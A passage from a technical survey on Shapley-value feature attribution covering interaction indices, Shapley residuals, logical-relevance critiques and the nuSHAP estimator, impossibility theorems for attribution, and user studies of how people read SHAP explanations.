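| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 3 | 18 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| $n$-Shapley values, $n = 2$ | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Faith-Shap and 2-Shapley values agree here, but they differ in games with an interaction among four players.

The disagreement arises because the usual axioms, extended to groups, no longer determine a single rule. Each proposal therefore adds a condition. Grabisch and Roubens drop efficiency and require a pair's score to equal one feature's credit when the other is always present minus its credit when the other is always absent. Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and require that an interaction among many features go only to the largest groups the index reports, so the bonus of 6 goes entirely to the three pairs.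 Tsai and colleagues also keep efficiency, but require the scores to approximate the worth of every coalition as closely as possible.

Dhamdhere and colleagues count the first model in favour of Shapley–Taylor, which gives each feature a score of 1, the amount it adds by itself. Under the 2-Shapley correction, a bonus of $c$ lowers each feature's score to $1 - c/6$, which is negative when $c > 6$. (The paper prints $1 - c/3$, which doesn't match its own definitions.) They also argue that pairs in a majority vote should not get 0, because the vote depends entirely on interaction. But the index gives 0 because it takes the plain average of two opposite interactions, +1 and −1, which cancel just as opposite contributions can cancel in a Shapley value.

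Interaction indices can disagree even on the sign of an interaction. In a counterexample from Tsai and colleagues, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, so one might expect scores near 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody can do the task alone, and each pair +0.1, which makes friction look like cooperation. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.

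Faith-Shap fits the larger teams in this example much better than Shapley–Taylor does, but its scores imply that one person working alone would produce 0.95. The true figure is 0, which Shapley–Taylor gives correctly. Neither index can reproduce the outputs of all 2,048 possible teams with 66 scores, so the choice between them depends on which teams the user cares about.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if no interaction in the model involves more than $n$ features, then $n$-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all agree under the interventional value function when they report groups of up to $n$. So if their scores for pairs differ by more than estimation error, the model must contain interactions among three or more features.

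### Measuring what one number leaves out

*Shapley Residuals* takes a more modest approach, which keeps one credit per feature and adds a warning when that credit is incomplete. The method treats coalitions as the corners of a cube in $d$ dimensions, with an edge wherever one player joins. For player $i$, write $i$'s marginal contribution on every edge where $i$ joins and 0 on every other edge. If $i$ adds the same amount to every coalition, these numbers are exactly the steps between the corners of some game $v_i$. Otherwise, the method uses least squares to find the game whose steps come closest:

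$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i$$

Here $\nabla_i v$ is the list of numbers on the edges, $\nabla v_i$ is the list of steps in the closest game, and $r_i$ is the residual. The worth of the full coalition in $v_i$ is $i$'s Shapley value, so the residual is the part of $i$'s marginal contributions that the Shapley value doesn't capture.

The residuals distinguish $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ from $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, although the two models have identical attributions. In the first model, the residual of $x_1$ is zero. The residuals of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nonzero but sum to zero, which shows that these two features interact only with each other. In the second model, all the residuals are zero.

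A more troubling example is an imaginary university that scores applicants by gender $g$ and department $d$, each coded as 1 or −1, using $f = g + d - 2gd$, and admits those who score above 0. A woman ($g = 1$) who applies to department 1 gets $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If the features are independent and each averages 0, the woman's gender adds 1 to the empty coalition and −1 to the coalition containing her department. These contributions average to 0, so her gender has a Shapley value of 0, as does her department by the same calculation.

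The residuals in this case are not zero, which would alert an auditor, as would explaining the decision instead of the score. The university admits applicants whose two codes differ, which is the exclusive-or function again, and each code gets a credit of −1/4 for her rejection. The credits for her score are zero because it happens to equal the average, which leaves no difference to explain. To find out whether gender affected the decision, an auditor needs to compare her with an otherwise identical man.

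Cancellation also occurs in trained models. Kumar and colleagues fitted a small decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. For one case, the average prediction is 0.24 with neither feature known, 0.40 with only the light level known, 0.25 with only the hour known, and 0.01 with both known. Light contributes +0.16 when it is added first and −0.24 when it is added second, which average to a Shapley value of −0.04. The interaction between light and hour is −0.40, ten times as large.

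The length of a residual doesn't show what kind of interaction is present. For two players it equals half the absolute value of the pair's dividend, so it is 1/2 for both the two different keys and the two copies. A user would need the sign of the pair's interaction to tell the two cases apart.

### Scoring whole coalitions

Instead of dividing credit, one can ask which set of features is enough to produce the output. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, score each coalition $C$ by how far fixing its values raises the probability of the observed outcome $y$:

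$$\mathcal{E}(C) = 1 - \frac{\log P(Y = y \mid do(X_C = x_C))}{\log P(Y = y)}$$

A score of 1 means the coalition guarantees the outcome, 0 means fixing its values makes no difference, and a negative score means fixing them makes the outcome less likely. Their example is a computer system that fails only if both of its parts are faulty. The parts are faulty independently, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8. The table compares the scores with Shapley values for the probability of the observed outcome, and also includes the exclusive-or function.

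| Outcome | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System fails, both parts faulty | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.81 and 0.11 |
| System works, neither part faulty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 and 0.04 |
| Exclusive-or is 0 at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

When the system works, either healthy part is a complete explanation, so each gets a full score rather than half. For exclusive-or, neither feature explains anything alone, but the two together explain the output completely. The scores can reflect both cases because they don't have to add up to a fixed total.

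The method checks coalitions in order of size and returns the smallest ones whose score reaches a chosen threshold. If a coalition has a score of 1, changing other features can't alter the outcome while the coalition's values stay fixed. A refused borrower can learn from this which features would have to change, but not which new values would be enough. Oesterle and colleagues assume that the causal structure is known, which is a strong requirement for a real system but easy to meet for a model's inputs and output.

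### The price of more detail

A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. For $d$ features, calculating every group's dividend exactly requires evaluating all $2^d$ coalitions, and each evaluation may be an average over many runs of the model. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit for residuals at 20 to 30 features. Witter and colleagues note that exact Shapley values are generally feasible only for models whose structure an algorithm can exploit, such as decision trees.

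Sampling helps, and some indices need fewer samples than others. On film reviews with 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 model evaluations to estimate Faith-Shap's pair scores to a given accuracy, compared with about 2,800 for Shapley–Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index. Dhamdhere and colleagues used another shortcut for text, selecting the features with the largest attributions and looking for interactions only among those. This could miss features whose contributions cancel out, like gender in the admissions example.

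Interactions among many features are also hard to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, a version of exclusive-or for continuous features. With enough samples, they could precisely measure an interaction among three features. They could reliably detect an interaction among seven features, but could not measure it precisely even with a million samples for estimating the value function. Using too few samples also produced false interactions among smaller groups of features.

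Even if the estimates are perfect, people have to read them, and an explanation of a 20-feature model that stops at pairs has 210 numbers. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether people would make better decisions with residuals. A model with many interactions can still be easy to understand. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high degrees of interaction in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar cases in its training data. Showing a user those few cases would explain the prediction better than a list of scores.

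## Small classifiers in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

Some researchers use formal logic to find the sets of features that guarantee a prediction, then use those sets to judge which features matter. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared these judgments with exact Shapley values and found that the two often disagree. Their models have only a few features, which are independent, and every combination of values can occur, so the disagreement can't come from correlation, impossible inputs or estimation error.

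### Relevance as a logical property

A coalition $S$ is sufficient for the prediction at $x$ if every input that agrees with $x$ on the features in $S$ gets the same output:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S$$

A sufficient coalition is minimal if removing any of its features makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient coalition, and irrelevant otherwise. Without the word "minimal", every feature would count as relevant, because the coalition of all features is always sufficient.

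Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of a selector with three features, each 0 or 1. It returns $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1, and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient coalition is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and both $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ are minimal sufficient coalitions. All three features are therefore relevant, including $x_1$, although changing $x_1$ alone would leave the output at 1.

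One can also define relevance by which features must change for the output to change. To change the output at (1, 1, 1), one must change either $x_2$ or both $x_1$ and $x_3$. A feature belongs to some minimal set of such changes exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient coalition. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, conclude that an irrelevant feature is "absolutely unimportant for the prediction". Such a feature is not needed to guarantee the output or to change the output, so a rule that mentioned it would be longer than necessary.

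### An irrelevant feature with all the credit

Suppose a model has two binary features and outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 4 when $x_2 = 0$ and 0 when $x_2 = 1$. All four inputs are equally likely, and we want to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1).

| Coalition $S$ | Inputs that agree with (1, 1) on $S$ | Their outputs | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 4, 0, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
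| $x_1$ | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The credits are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The value $x_1 = 1$ guarantees the output by itself, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not, yet $x_2$ gets all the credit. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) presents a family of such models. If we replace the outputs 4 and 0 with $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is still 0 and that of $x_2$ is $\alpha$. We can therefore give $x_2$ any credit we like by changing outputs that occur only when $x_1 = 0$.

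*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a similar example, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The prediction is 1 for every honours student. For other students it is 0 unless they study arts, in which case it is 7 for those from urban households and 4 for the rest. For an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, the Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for household and −0.5 for field of study. If the predictions of 7 and 4 are changed to 3 and 2, the values become 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22. Honours status moves from last to first by absolute value, although no prediction for an honours student has changed.

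The value in the original version is zero because positive and negative contributions cancel. If we know nothing else about the student, honours status lowers the expected number of activities by 0.42. Once we know that the student studies sciences, honours status raises the expected number by 0.5, because the prediction for other science students is 0.

### How often the two disagree

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions with four binary features and a binary output. Each function has 16 possible inputs. The last row of the table shows a further kind of failure that Marques-Silva reports for the same functions. "More credit" means a larger absolute Shapley value.

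| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Cases among 1,048,576 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets credit | 99.7% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature gets more credit than a relevant one | 61.7% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature gets no credit | 11.9% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature gets credit and a relevant one gets none | 4.0% | 5,728 |
| An irrelevant feature gets more credit than every other feature | 1.9% | 1,664 |

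Misleading rankings are less common than the percentages of functions suggest. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 61.7% of functions, but in only about 10% of predictions. Irrelevant features get credit much more often, in about 96% of the 816,384 cases where a feature is irrelevant to a non-constant function's prediction for a given input.

In the two-feature model and the original college example, every relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero one, which is not true of any function in the search.

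Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public data sets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features. The share of predictions in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one ranged from 3% to 59% across the data sets, and was more than half in three of them. No relevant feature had a Shapley value of exactly zero. The SHAP software ordered the features exactly as the true Shapley values did in only 3.5% of 3,200 predictions, so its users also face estimation error.

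The failures also occur in models without class labels or sudden jumps in the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, review examples that include regression trees, models with real-valued features and a Lipschitz-continuous model, meaning one with a limit on how fast its output can change. That model has two features between 0 and 2 and outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. At (1, 1), $x_1$ again gets 0 and $x_2$ gets all the credit. They also report failures in models that are differentiable any number of times. For numerical outputs, the logical test needs a threshold for how close two outputs must be to count as the same. These examples prove that the failures are possible in such models, but not that they are common.

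### What the credits do explain

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they serve a different purpose, which is to divide the difference between the output and the average output among the features. In the two-feature model, they explain why the output is 1 and not the average of 1.5. The value of $x_2$ matters here because the average output is 2.5 when $x_2 = 0$ and 0.5 when $x_2 = 1$. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ rules out the one input with an output of 4, which is the only reason the average is above 1, so a negative credit for $x_2$ is correct.

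The zero for $x_1$ is harder to defend, even as an answer to that question. Knowing $x_1$ alone lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, which is the entire drop. If we already know $x_2$, learning $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. These two effects cancel, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero even though $x_1$ made a difference in both cases.

The reply works better for many of the failures in the search. Marques-Silva illustrates irrelevance with a model that returns 1 if at least one of four features is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 1), the last feature guarantees an output of 1, so the other three are irrelevant. The Shapley values are 0.23 for the last feature and −0.06 for each of the others. A feature with a value of 0 makes an output of 1 less likely, so the small negative values describe the model correctly.

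Ranking by absolute value also counts evidence against the output as importance. In one of Huang and Marques-Silva's cases, an irrelevant feature gets −0.17 and the three relevant ones get 0.12 each. The irrelevant feature is 0. If it were 1, the output would be 1 whatever the other values, so the output can be 0 only when this feature is 0. Ranking by signed value would put this feature last instead of first.

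The underlying disagreement is about whether a model's behaviour at other inputs should affect the ranking of features for a given input. *Explainability is Not a Game* objects that predictions for inputs "essentially unrelated with the given instance" can change this ranking. But Shapley values compare a prediction with the average prediction, which requires other inputs, so this is an objection to the comparison itself.

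In 2025, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik published a different defence of SHAP, which Létoffé and colleagues quote. They acknowledged its limitations but pointed to its "demonstrated effectiveness", its contribution to discoveries in science and business, and more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of publications that rely on SHAP. They also reject the suggestion that experts check SHAP's results, because they consider such checks error-prone for complex models. They are right about popularity, but their examples don't undermine every publication that relies on SHAP. Studies that read the credits as the factors that determined a prediction should be reassessed, but those that used them to explain differences from an average may be sound.

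### What a doctor or auditor wants to know

Suppose the two-feature model outputs a recommended number of days in hospital, where $x_1$ is a test result and $x_2$ is 1 for patients under 65. A doctor asks whether age affected the recommendation for a patient with both values equal to 1. It did not, since everyone with this test result gets one day, but a doctor relying on the Shapley values would focus on age. A hospital manager might instead ask why this patient's recommended stay is shorter than the average of 1.5 days, and Shapley values do address that question.

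Whether an auditor should report age as irrelevant depends on whether the audit covers one decision or the whole model. Age is irrelevant to this patient's recommendation, and an auditor of that decision should say so. Among patients with $x_1 = 0$, however, the model recommends four days for older people and none for younger ones. An auditor of the whole model must find this difference, and would miss it by checking only whether age is relevant for a single patient with $x_1 = 1$. The credit of −0.5 is a clue, but testing patients with $x_1 = 0$ is more direct, because both features are relevant to their recommendations.

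### Replacing the value function

In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) blame the value function and keep the Shapley formula. One modest fix, which Marques-Silva calls an initial compromise, is to explain whether the output stays the same instead of how large it is. The value of a coalition becomes the probability that an input gets the same output as the instance being explained, given that the two match on the coalition's features. In the two-feature model, this probability is 1/2 for the empty coalition, 1 for $x_1$, 1/2 for $x_2$ and 1 for both, so $x_1$ gets a Shapley value of 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0.

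This removes the influence of arbitrary numbers such as 4 and 7. It doesn't help with a model that outputs only 0 or 1, because each feature's credit stays the same size and at most changes sign.

The full repair asks whether a coalition guarantees the prediction:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature's credit is then the share of orderings of the features in which adding it completes a sufficient coalition. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used the same kind of game in 1954 to measure the power of voters, with winning coalitions in place of sufficient ones.

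| Prediction | Ordinary Shapley values | Values based on sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature model at (1, 1) | 0, −0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Selector at (1, 0, 1) | −0.25, −0.375, 0.125 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Selector at (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0.375, 0.125 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| At least one of four, at (0, 0, 0, 1) | −0.06, −0.06, −0.06, 0.23 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

For the selector at (1, 1, 1), the new game is the glove market again, with $x_2$ as the only left glove.

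The repaired credits are zero for irrelevant features, because adding one never makes an insufficient coalition sufficient. They are positive for relevant features, because adding one does this for at least one coalition. Adding a feature also never makes a sufficient coalition insufficient, so no negative contributions cancel the positive ones. Relabeling the other outputs doesn't change the credits, as long as the new labels differ from the output being explained. The credits also work for classes that aren't numbers, such as types of animal.

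However, the credits always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they don't show how far a feature moved the output or in which direction. A coalition that makes the output 99% certain but doesn't guarantee it is worth 0, the same as the empty coalition. And if the guarantee must cover every combination of feature values, even an input that can't occur may break it.

The repaired values are also hard to compute exactly. For a class of Boolean circuits called d-DNNFs, an algorithm can compute ordinary Shapley values in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. But Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for these circuits. Anyone who could compute a score that is zero for irrelevant features and no others could also decide relevance, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute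 such a score for all d-DNNFs unless P = NP. Létoffé and colleagues report that, as of 2026, nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for the repaired values.

### The nuSHAP prototype

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, therefore estimate the repaired values with a program called nuSHAP. It draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes a sufficient coalition. In their tests, they set it to give an estimate within 0.0015 of the exact value with at least 98.5% probability. An irrelevant feature always gets exactly 0 because it never completes a sufficient coalition.

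Checking sufficiency by logical reasoning is too slow for complex models, so nuSHAP uses a sample of inputs and their outputs. It treats a coalition of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features also has the same output. The time for one check grows in proportion to the number of sampled inputs times the number of features. Marques-Silva and his co-authors acknowledge that the resulting explanations are accurate for the sample but may not be accurate for the model.

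A seven-row sample from Marques-Silva's talk shows how much can depend on this. The task is to explain why the output is 1 at (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Output | Features equal to 1, for each input in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | First only; first and second; all four |
| 0 | None; third only; third and fourth; second and third |

In this sample, the first feature is sufficient alone, and so are the second and fourth together. The four features get credits of 2/3, 1/6, 0 and 1/6. Adding one row, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) with an output of 0, removes the first feature's lead. The first feature is no longer sufficient alone, and any two of the first, second and fourth features are now needed, so each of these three gets 1/3.

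Using samples also reintroduces two problems of the conditional value function. A feature that the model never uses can share credit with a feature whose value it always matches, and all features get equal credit if none of the input's feature values appears elsewhere in the sample.

Marques-Silva and his co-authors compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven data sets. They measured how similar the two methods' rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1, using the five highest-ranked features and giving the most weight to the top of the list. The table shows five of the data sets.

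| Data set | Model | Features | Average similarity | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Adult (census) | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

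They conclude that SHAP misleads in almost all of the tests. That follows only if nuSHAP gives the right ranking, and the two programs compute values for different games. The low similarities do show that the choice between the two questions matters for ordinary data sets as well as contrived ones. The running times may also measure different work, because nuSHAP reused the inputs that SHAP had sampled.

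In July 2026, at a conference on knowledge representation, Marques-Silva presented the same comparison and described nuSHAP as still a prototype.

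## What a person can conclude from an attribution

People who receive an attribution often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. A refused borrower, for instance, may read the lender's list of reasons as advice. A correct Shapley value can be bad advice even when a model has only one feature, so that nothing can correlate or interact. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score

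$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$$

where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the Shapley value is +2. Because the credit is positive and this person's $x$ is above average, they might try to raise $x$ further. But 2 is the highest possible score, and any change to $x$ lowers it.

A person also can't tell from the size of the credit whether raising or lowering a feature would improve their score. People with $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$ both score 1.75 and get a credit of +1.75, but the first would gain by raising $x$ and the second by lowering it. The credit correctly measures how far each score is above the average, but it doesn't measure the model's slope at that point. Dividing the credit by the feature's distance from its average gives the slope in a linear model, but not in a curved one.

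### A theorem about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Complete: the credits add up to the model's output minus its average output on the reference data. This is the efficiency axiom applied to models.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model.

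Interventional Shapley values, baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense when features are correlated, because a feature that the model ignores can still get credit.

The theorem also requires a rich class of models. For any behavior near the input, the class must include models that behave that way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The reference data must also include some values outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

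An example with one feature shows why. Let $x$ be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and suppose a person with $x = 0.5$ is considering changes of up to 0.2. Between 0.3 and 0.7, a rising model outputs $x - 0.5$ and a falling model outputs $0.5 - x$, so both output 0 for this person. Outside that range, which holds the other 80% of the data, each model can follow any continuous curve that averages −1.25. Both models then have an average output of −1, and both give the feature a credit of +1. If the curves averaged 0 instead, both credits would be 0. Changing the average outside the range can therefore produce any credit, whatever the model does near the input.

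With several features, we can use models that depend on only one. Linearity then reduces the calculation to the one-feature case, and completeness determines that feature's credit.

Any rule that turns the credit into a verdict of "rising" or "falling" must treat these two models alike. If it calls every rising model rising with a probability of at least 80%, it also calls some falling model rising with a probability of at least 80%. Someone who ignored the attribution and answered "rising" 80% of the time would do equally well by this standard. Bilodeau and colleagues write the result as

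$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict across all rising models, and specificity is the lowest such probability across all falling models. Random guessing achieves equality.

By the same argument, a Shapley value close to zero does not show that the output is unaffected by a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and co-authors, who took such values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result. A zero can also come from contributions that cancel, like the credit for gender in the university admissions example.

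For very small changes to an input, the model's gradient reliably predicts how the output will change, because it is the slope at that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to predict this however small the change is, because they also depend on the model's behaviour at reference cases far from the input.

A guarantee that must hold for every model could fail because of a few odd ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average over the simple models $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take $n = 2$, a feature with mean 0 and variance 0.75, and the input $x = 1$. The credit is $a/4 - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The credit is negative although the slope is positive whenever $a$ is between 1/2 and 4, which is true of 31% of the models. Across the cases their result covers, the credit and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the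 time.

### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks might still behave better than the theorem implies. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 test cases per data set, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They then tested whether attributions could predict the answers to two questions.

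The recourse question was whether raising the feature would give a higher output than lowering it. The spurious-feature question was whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

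The recourse test was somewhat unfair to SHAP because it compared the credit with a fixed threshold and ignored whether the feature was above or below its average. Even in a linear model with a positive slope, everyone below the average gets a negative credit, so this rule would give many of them the wrong direction. That may also be why Integrated Gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since no value lies below the minimum. The experiment still tests a common use, because people read a positive credit as a reason to raise a feature. The theorem also covers users who take the feature's value into account, because it fixes the input.

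### Running the model again

Someone with access to the model can try the change. In the opening example, the model outputs 1.99 at both $x = 0.9$ and $x = 1.1$, so two extra runs show that a small step in either direction lowers the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs can also find spurious features if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Any noticeable change in output must then extend over some share $q$ of the feature's range. The chance that $n$ random values all miss it is $(1-q)^n$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. If the output doesn't respond to the feature, the test never detects a change.

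In their example, the user wants to know whether a 5% change to the ten pixels of a watermark can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect this with over 90% probability. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so the result proves that the question can be answered but doesn't provide a practical method for large inputs.

### When an explanation rules something out

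The theorem covers only changes near the input. It has no bearing on whether a feature is logically relevant, and a Shapley value can still divide up the gap between a prediction and the average. The theorem also doesn't apply to restricted classes of models, such as linear ones.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a much weaker standard than correctly predicting the model's response. A user knows the class of models and one prediction, then receives an explanation of that prediction. The explanation counts as informative if, for a random sample of other cases, it rules out some pattern of predictions that was possible before.

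Interventional Shapley values fail even this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. The credits for an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled case in its own tiny region that shares no feature value with the input. The tree can therefore make any predictions on the sample without changing the credits.

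Shapley values become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so if matching a large sample takes all of them, the tree cannot also be adjusted to change its Shapley values. This guarantee is weak, because a depth of 20 requires a sample of about a million cases, and ruling out a single pattern may be useless.

Generalized additive models also fail the test if their curves can be trees of any depth. Shapley values recover each feature's curve in such a model, as shown earlier, but one explanation gives only one point on each curve. If the curve can jump anywhere, that point doesn't constrain the rest. Günther and colleagues conclude that this is not a flaw in the explanation methods, because no short explanation of one prediction can determine an arbitrarily complex model. They suggest supplementing explanations with further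 information, such as how stable the model is near the input.

### Reviewers who see Shapley values

People who use attributions at work don't apply formal tests, so researchers also have to measure what they do. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,735 reviews in which 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky. The cases came from four public data sets on maternal health, credit and income, and from a company's own records of card payments.

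Reviewers saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short written reasons derived from them. The study compared eight versions of the Shapley value with a control that had no explanation. Each reviewer saw different versions in random order without knowing which was which. The display format was the same for every version, so any difference between versions had to come from the Shapley values themselves.

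The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the reviewer's experience. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all the explanations.

| How the method fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniformly random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
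| Interventional, values from the same case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Interventional, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Similar cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of Shapley values reliably improved reviewers' accuracy, but several made reviewers more confident. Confidence rose most with the conditional version and with the versions that used averages or similar cases with a different prediction. It hardly rose with the version that used uniformly random values, so the effect depends on the value function.

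Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Their results are consistent with that, but higher confidence doesn't prove that people followed bad advice. Reviewers were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth, which could mean that they trusted the score or that the same cases were hard for both the reviewers and the model. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the version with the highest odds ratio, 1.19, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, which is compatible with anything from a small harm to a moderate benefit.

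Researchers usually compare explanation methods with automatic measures instead of user studies. One measure removes features in order of credit and tracks how quickly the model becomes uncertain, and another adds them back. Others give higher scores to explanations that concentrate credit on few features or that stay the same after small changes to the input. None of these measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence among the reviewers, and people were less confident when the credit was concentrated on fewer features.

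Filling in zeros scored best on removing features, but reviewers found it the least clear. Using cases with outputs in a chosen range scored best on adding features back and on concentration, but reviewers found it the second least clear. Accuracy didn't differ reliably between versions, so the study couldn't test whether any automatic measure predicts better decisions.

### How data scientists read the plots

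Earlier studies had found that specialists misread SHAP. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists a model of people's incomes and planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the plots at that age. Five of the data scientists used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, whose curves can be plotted directly.

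On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the study raised. Four of the eleven questioned the spike, and three noticed that two columns held the same information about education. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant looked at the spike and wrote that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". Several trusted SHAP because it was popular, including one who admitted not fully understanding what the values were.

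Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis in the plot for a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. These figures include users of both tools, but SHAP users answered fewer questions about the plots correctly than users of the additive model.

Some participants saw plots relabeled so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. People with more experience in machine learning gave lower ratings. The plots helped some participants, including one with only two months' experience who was worried by the spike in age, find real faults. But every participant had a tool, so we can't tell from the study how many faults people would have found without one.

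### Conclusions about the market

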